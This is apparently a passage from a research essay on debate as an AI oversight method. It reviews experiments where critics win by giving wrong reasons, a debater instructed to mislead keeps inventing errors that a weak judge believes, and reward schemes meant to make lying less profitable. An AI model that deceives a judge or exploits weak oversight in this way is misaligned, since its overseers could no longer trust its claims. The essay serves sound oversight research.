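### More rounds and stronger critics

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many statements and selecting the ones that worked best on the judge. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. The judge, a weaker model, read the debate and then gave the probability that each solution was correct.

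Picking the best of n random solutions puts more pressure on the proposer as n grows. If r is a solution's place in the pool of 50, counting up from the one the judge likes least, its chance of being the one picked is

(r/50)^n − ((r − 1)/50)^n.

With n = 10, the judge's favorite has an 18% chance of being selected, up from 2% in a random draw, and there is an 89% chance of selecting one of the judge's ten favorites. Arcadia Alignment selected critiques the same way, preferring those that most lowered the proposer's chance of winning.

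On programming questions without a critic, picking solutions that the judge liked lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further. The reply also helped on grid puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Choosing stronger critiques or replies made no measurable difference overall, so the study found no benefit from self-play. It could have missed a small one, because the estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter. The prompts also forbade the critic to concede, which rules out a critic that approves a solution first and condemns it later.

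Arcadia Alignment noticed that a judge can already be suspicious of a critic by the time it finds a real flaw. The critics had no private reasoning, so they often raised a flaw, found that it was not one, and looked for another. A judge that reacts this way punishes a critic for correcting itself openly, whereas the July judge rewarded one that confidently reversed itself.

Two of the published critiques contradict each other, and a judge who saw both would have had reason to doubt them. Both concern a program meant to compute the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two leaves, the program gives 6. One critique also got 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The other got 4 and called the program wrong, and the judge's estimate was zero.

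The true answer is 5. The walk takes one step to the first leaf, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other leaf. The second critique therefore gave a wrong reason for rejecting a program that was in fact wrong, and it won. The judge read each critique in a separate debate, so it could not see that the same model had given two different answers.

### Training the prover and the estimator

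In theory, prover-estimator debate punishes contradictions directly, because the estimator loses points when its probabilities for the subclaims do not fit its probability for the main claim. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play it, using reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Larger models judged the final claim.

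The models learned little. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover usually earned a negative reward and barely changed from the untrained model. The larger models did no better. Their estimates kept fluctuating, and their rewards were near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the claims they should have supported, and the estimator answered close to 50% at every level.

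Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not carry over to this kind of training, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence does not establish this, because their prover hardly changed and so the results cannot show how the incentives would affect a capable one. Guan and Hou themselves list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes.

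They also changed the estimator's reward to score each probability separately, by its squared distance from the truth, instead of comparing probabilities between levels. Suppose a claim is true exactly when two independent subclaims are both true, and the estimator gives all three a 50% chance. The subclaims' probabilities imply 25% for the main claim, so the estimator has contradicted itself, but this score has no separate penalty for the mismatch. The experiment therefore did not test whether punishing such contradictions would work.

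### A reward for lying less

Barnes and colleagues worried that two lying debaters might get no reward for lying slightly less. A reader replied that the worse liar would be caught first. Who is right depends on how the judge treats lies.

Suppose two debaters each make ten statements, and each statement has a 50% chance of being a lie. One debater then lowers its chance to 40%. If the judge favors a debater only when all ten of its statements are honest, and otherwise picks the winner at random, the improved debater wins 50.3% of debates, because it still has just a 0.6% chance of making ten honest statements.

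Suppose instead that the judge catches every lie and rules against the first debater to lie in a round where the other is honest. In any round, the chance that only the improved debater lies is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and the chance that only its opponent lies is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The improved debater therefore wins about 60% of debates, which gives debaters a strong incentive to be honest.

The reply depends on how many lies the judge catches. If the judge catches one in ten and picks a winner at random when it catches none, the improved debater wins only about 53% of the time. This advantage disappears if the judge notices lies but doesn't act on them, and it reverses if the lies win votes, as the critic's lies did in the July experiment.

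Kenton and colleagues ran the closest test of this worry. They told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to mislead the judge, then trained both against the weakened judge. Alice soon ignored her instruction and solved the problems, and her peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without the misleading prompts. Bob invented errors throughout, and the judge kept believing him.

Training pushed one liar towards the truth, while the other kept lying. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way for Alice to win. She also recovered when she trained without Bob under the normal judge, so her honesty did not depend on an opponent exposing her. The test is also mild, because a model told to lie may give up lying more easily than one that has learned to lie.

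Training an honest critic may also be hard. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant defending Alice or refuting her. Bob improved only slowly, although in a separate run he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade to reward good explanations reliably.

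### Frozen copies in training

No published experiment appears to have used frozen copies to train or test debaters in debates between language models. None of the five studies from 2026 questioned copies of a debater about what it had meant or counted contradictions. The July team found the reversal by reading transcripts. The studies differ in what a debater had to settle in advance and who chose the point of attack.

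| Study | Settled before the attack | Who chose what to attack |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 experiment | The proposed solution | The critic, which could also change sides |
| Kenton and colleagues | Alice's solution | Bob |
| Elasky and colleagues | The proposer's answer and the critic's side | The critic |
| Arcadia Alignment | The proposed solution | The critic |
| Guan and Hou | The estimator's probabilities in each round | The prover |

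Only Guan and Hou's debates had branches. In the other four studies, the proposer could not rewrite its solution after the attack, but it could reinterpret a vague step. Programs, grids and maths answers leave little room for reinterpretation, so these experiments provide little evidence about adaptive lies in ordinary language.

Kenton and colleagues saved copies of their debaters during training. They matched versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different stages against each other to see whether either was still improving. These versions have different weights, so they are not frozen copies of a single debater.

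Arcadia Alignment's method already produces most of the data needed to look for adaptive answers. Each solution faces 50 different critiques, and the proposer writes 20 replies to each. A designer could compare these replies to see whether the proposer explains the same step differently depending on the attack. This comparison would suit arguments in ordinary language better than programs, because ordinary language gives the proposer more meanings to choose from.

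Before training on a judge's verdicts, a designer should also test how the judge reacts to contradictions. The designer can take debates with known answers and prepare three versions of each: the original, one in which the debater arguing for the wrong answer contradicts itself, and one in which the debater arguing for the right answer contradicts itself just as obviously. If the verdicts barely change, training on them will not teach debaters to be consistent. If both kinds of contradiction reduce a debater's chance of winning equally, training will punish honest debaters for their slips, and the designer may need to let them correct a mistake before the judge decides.
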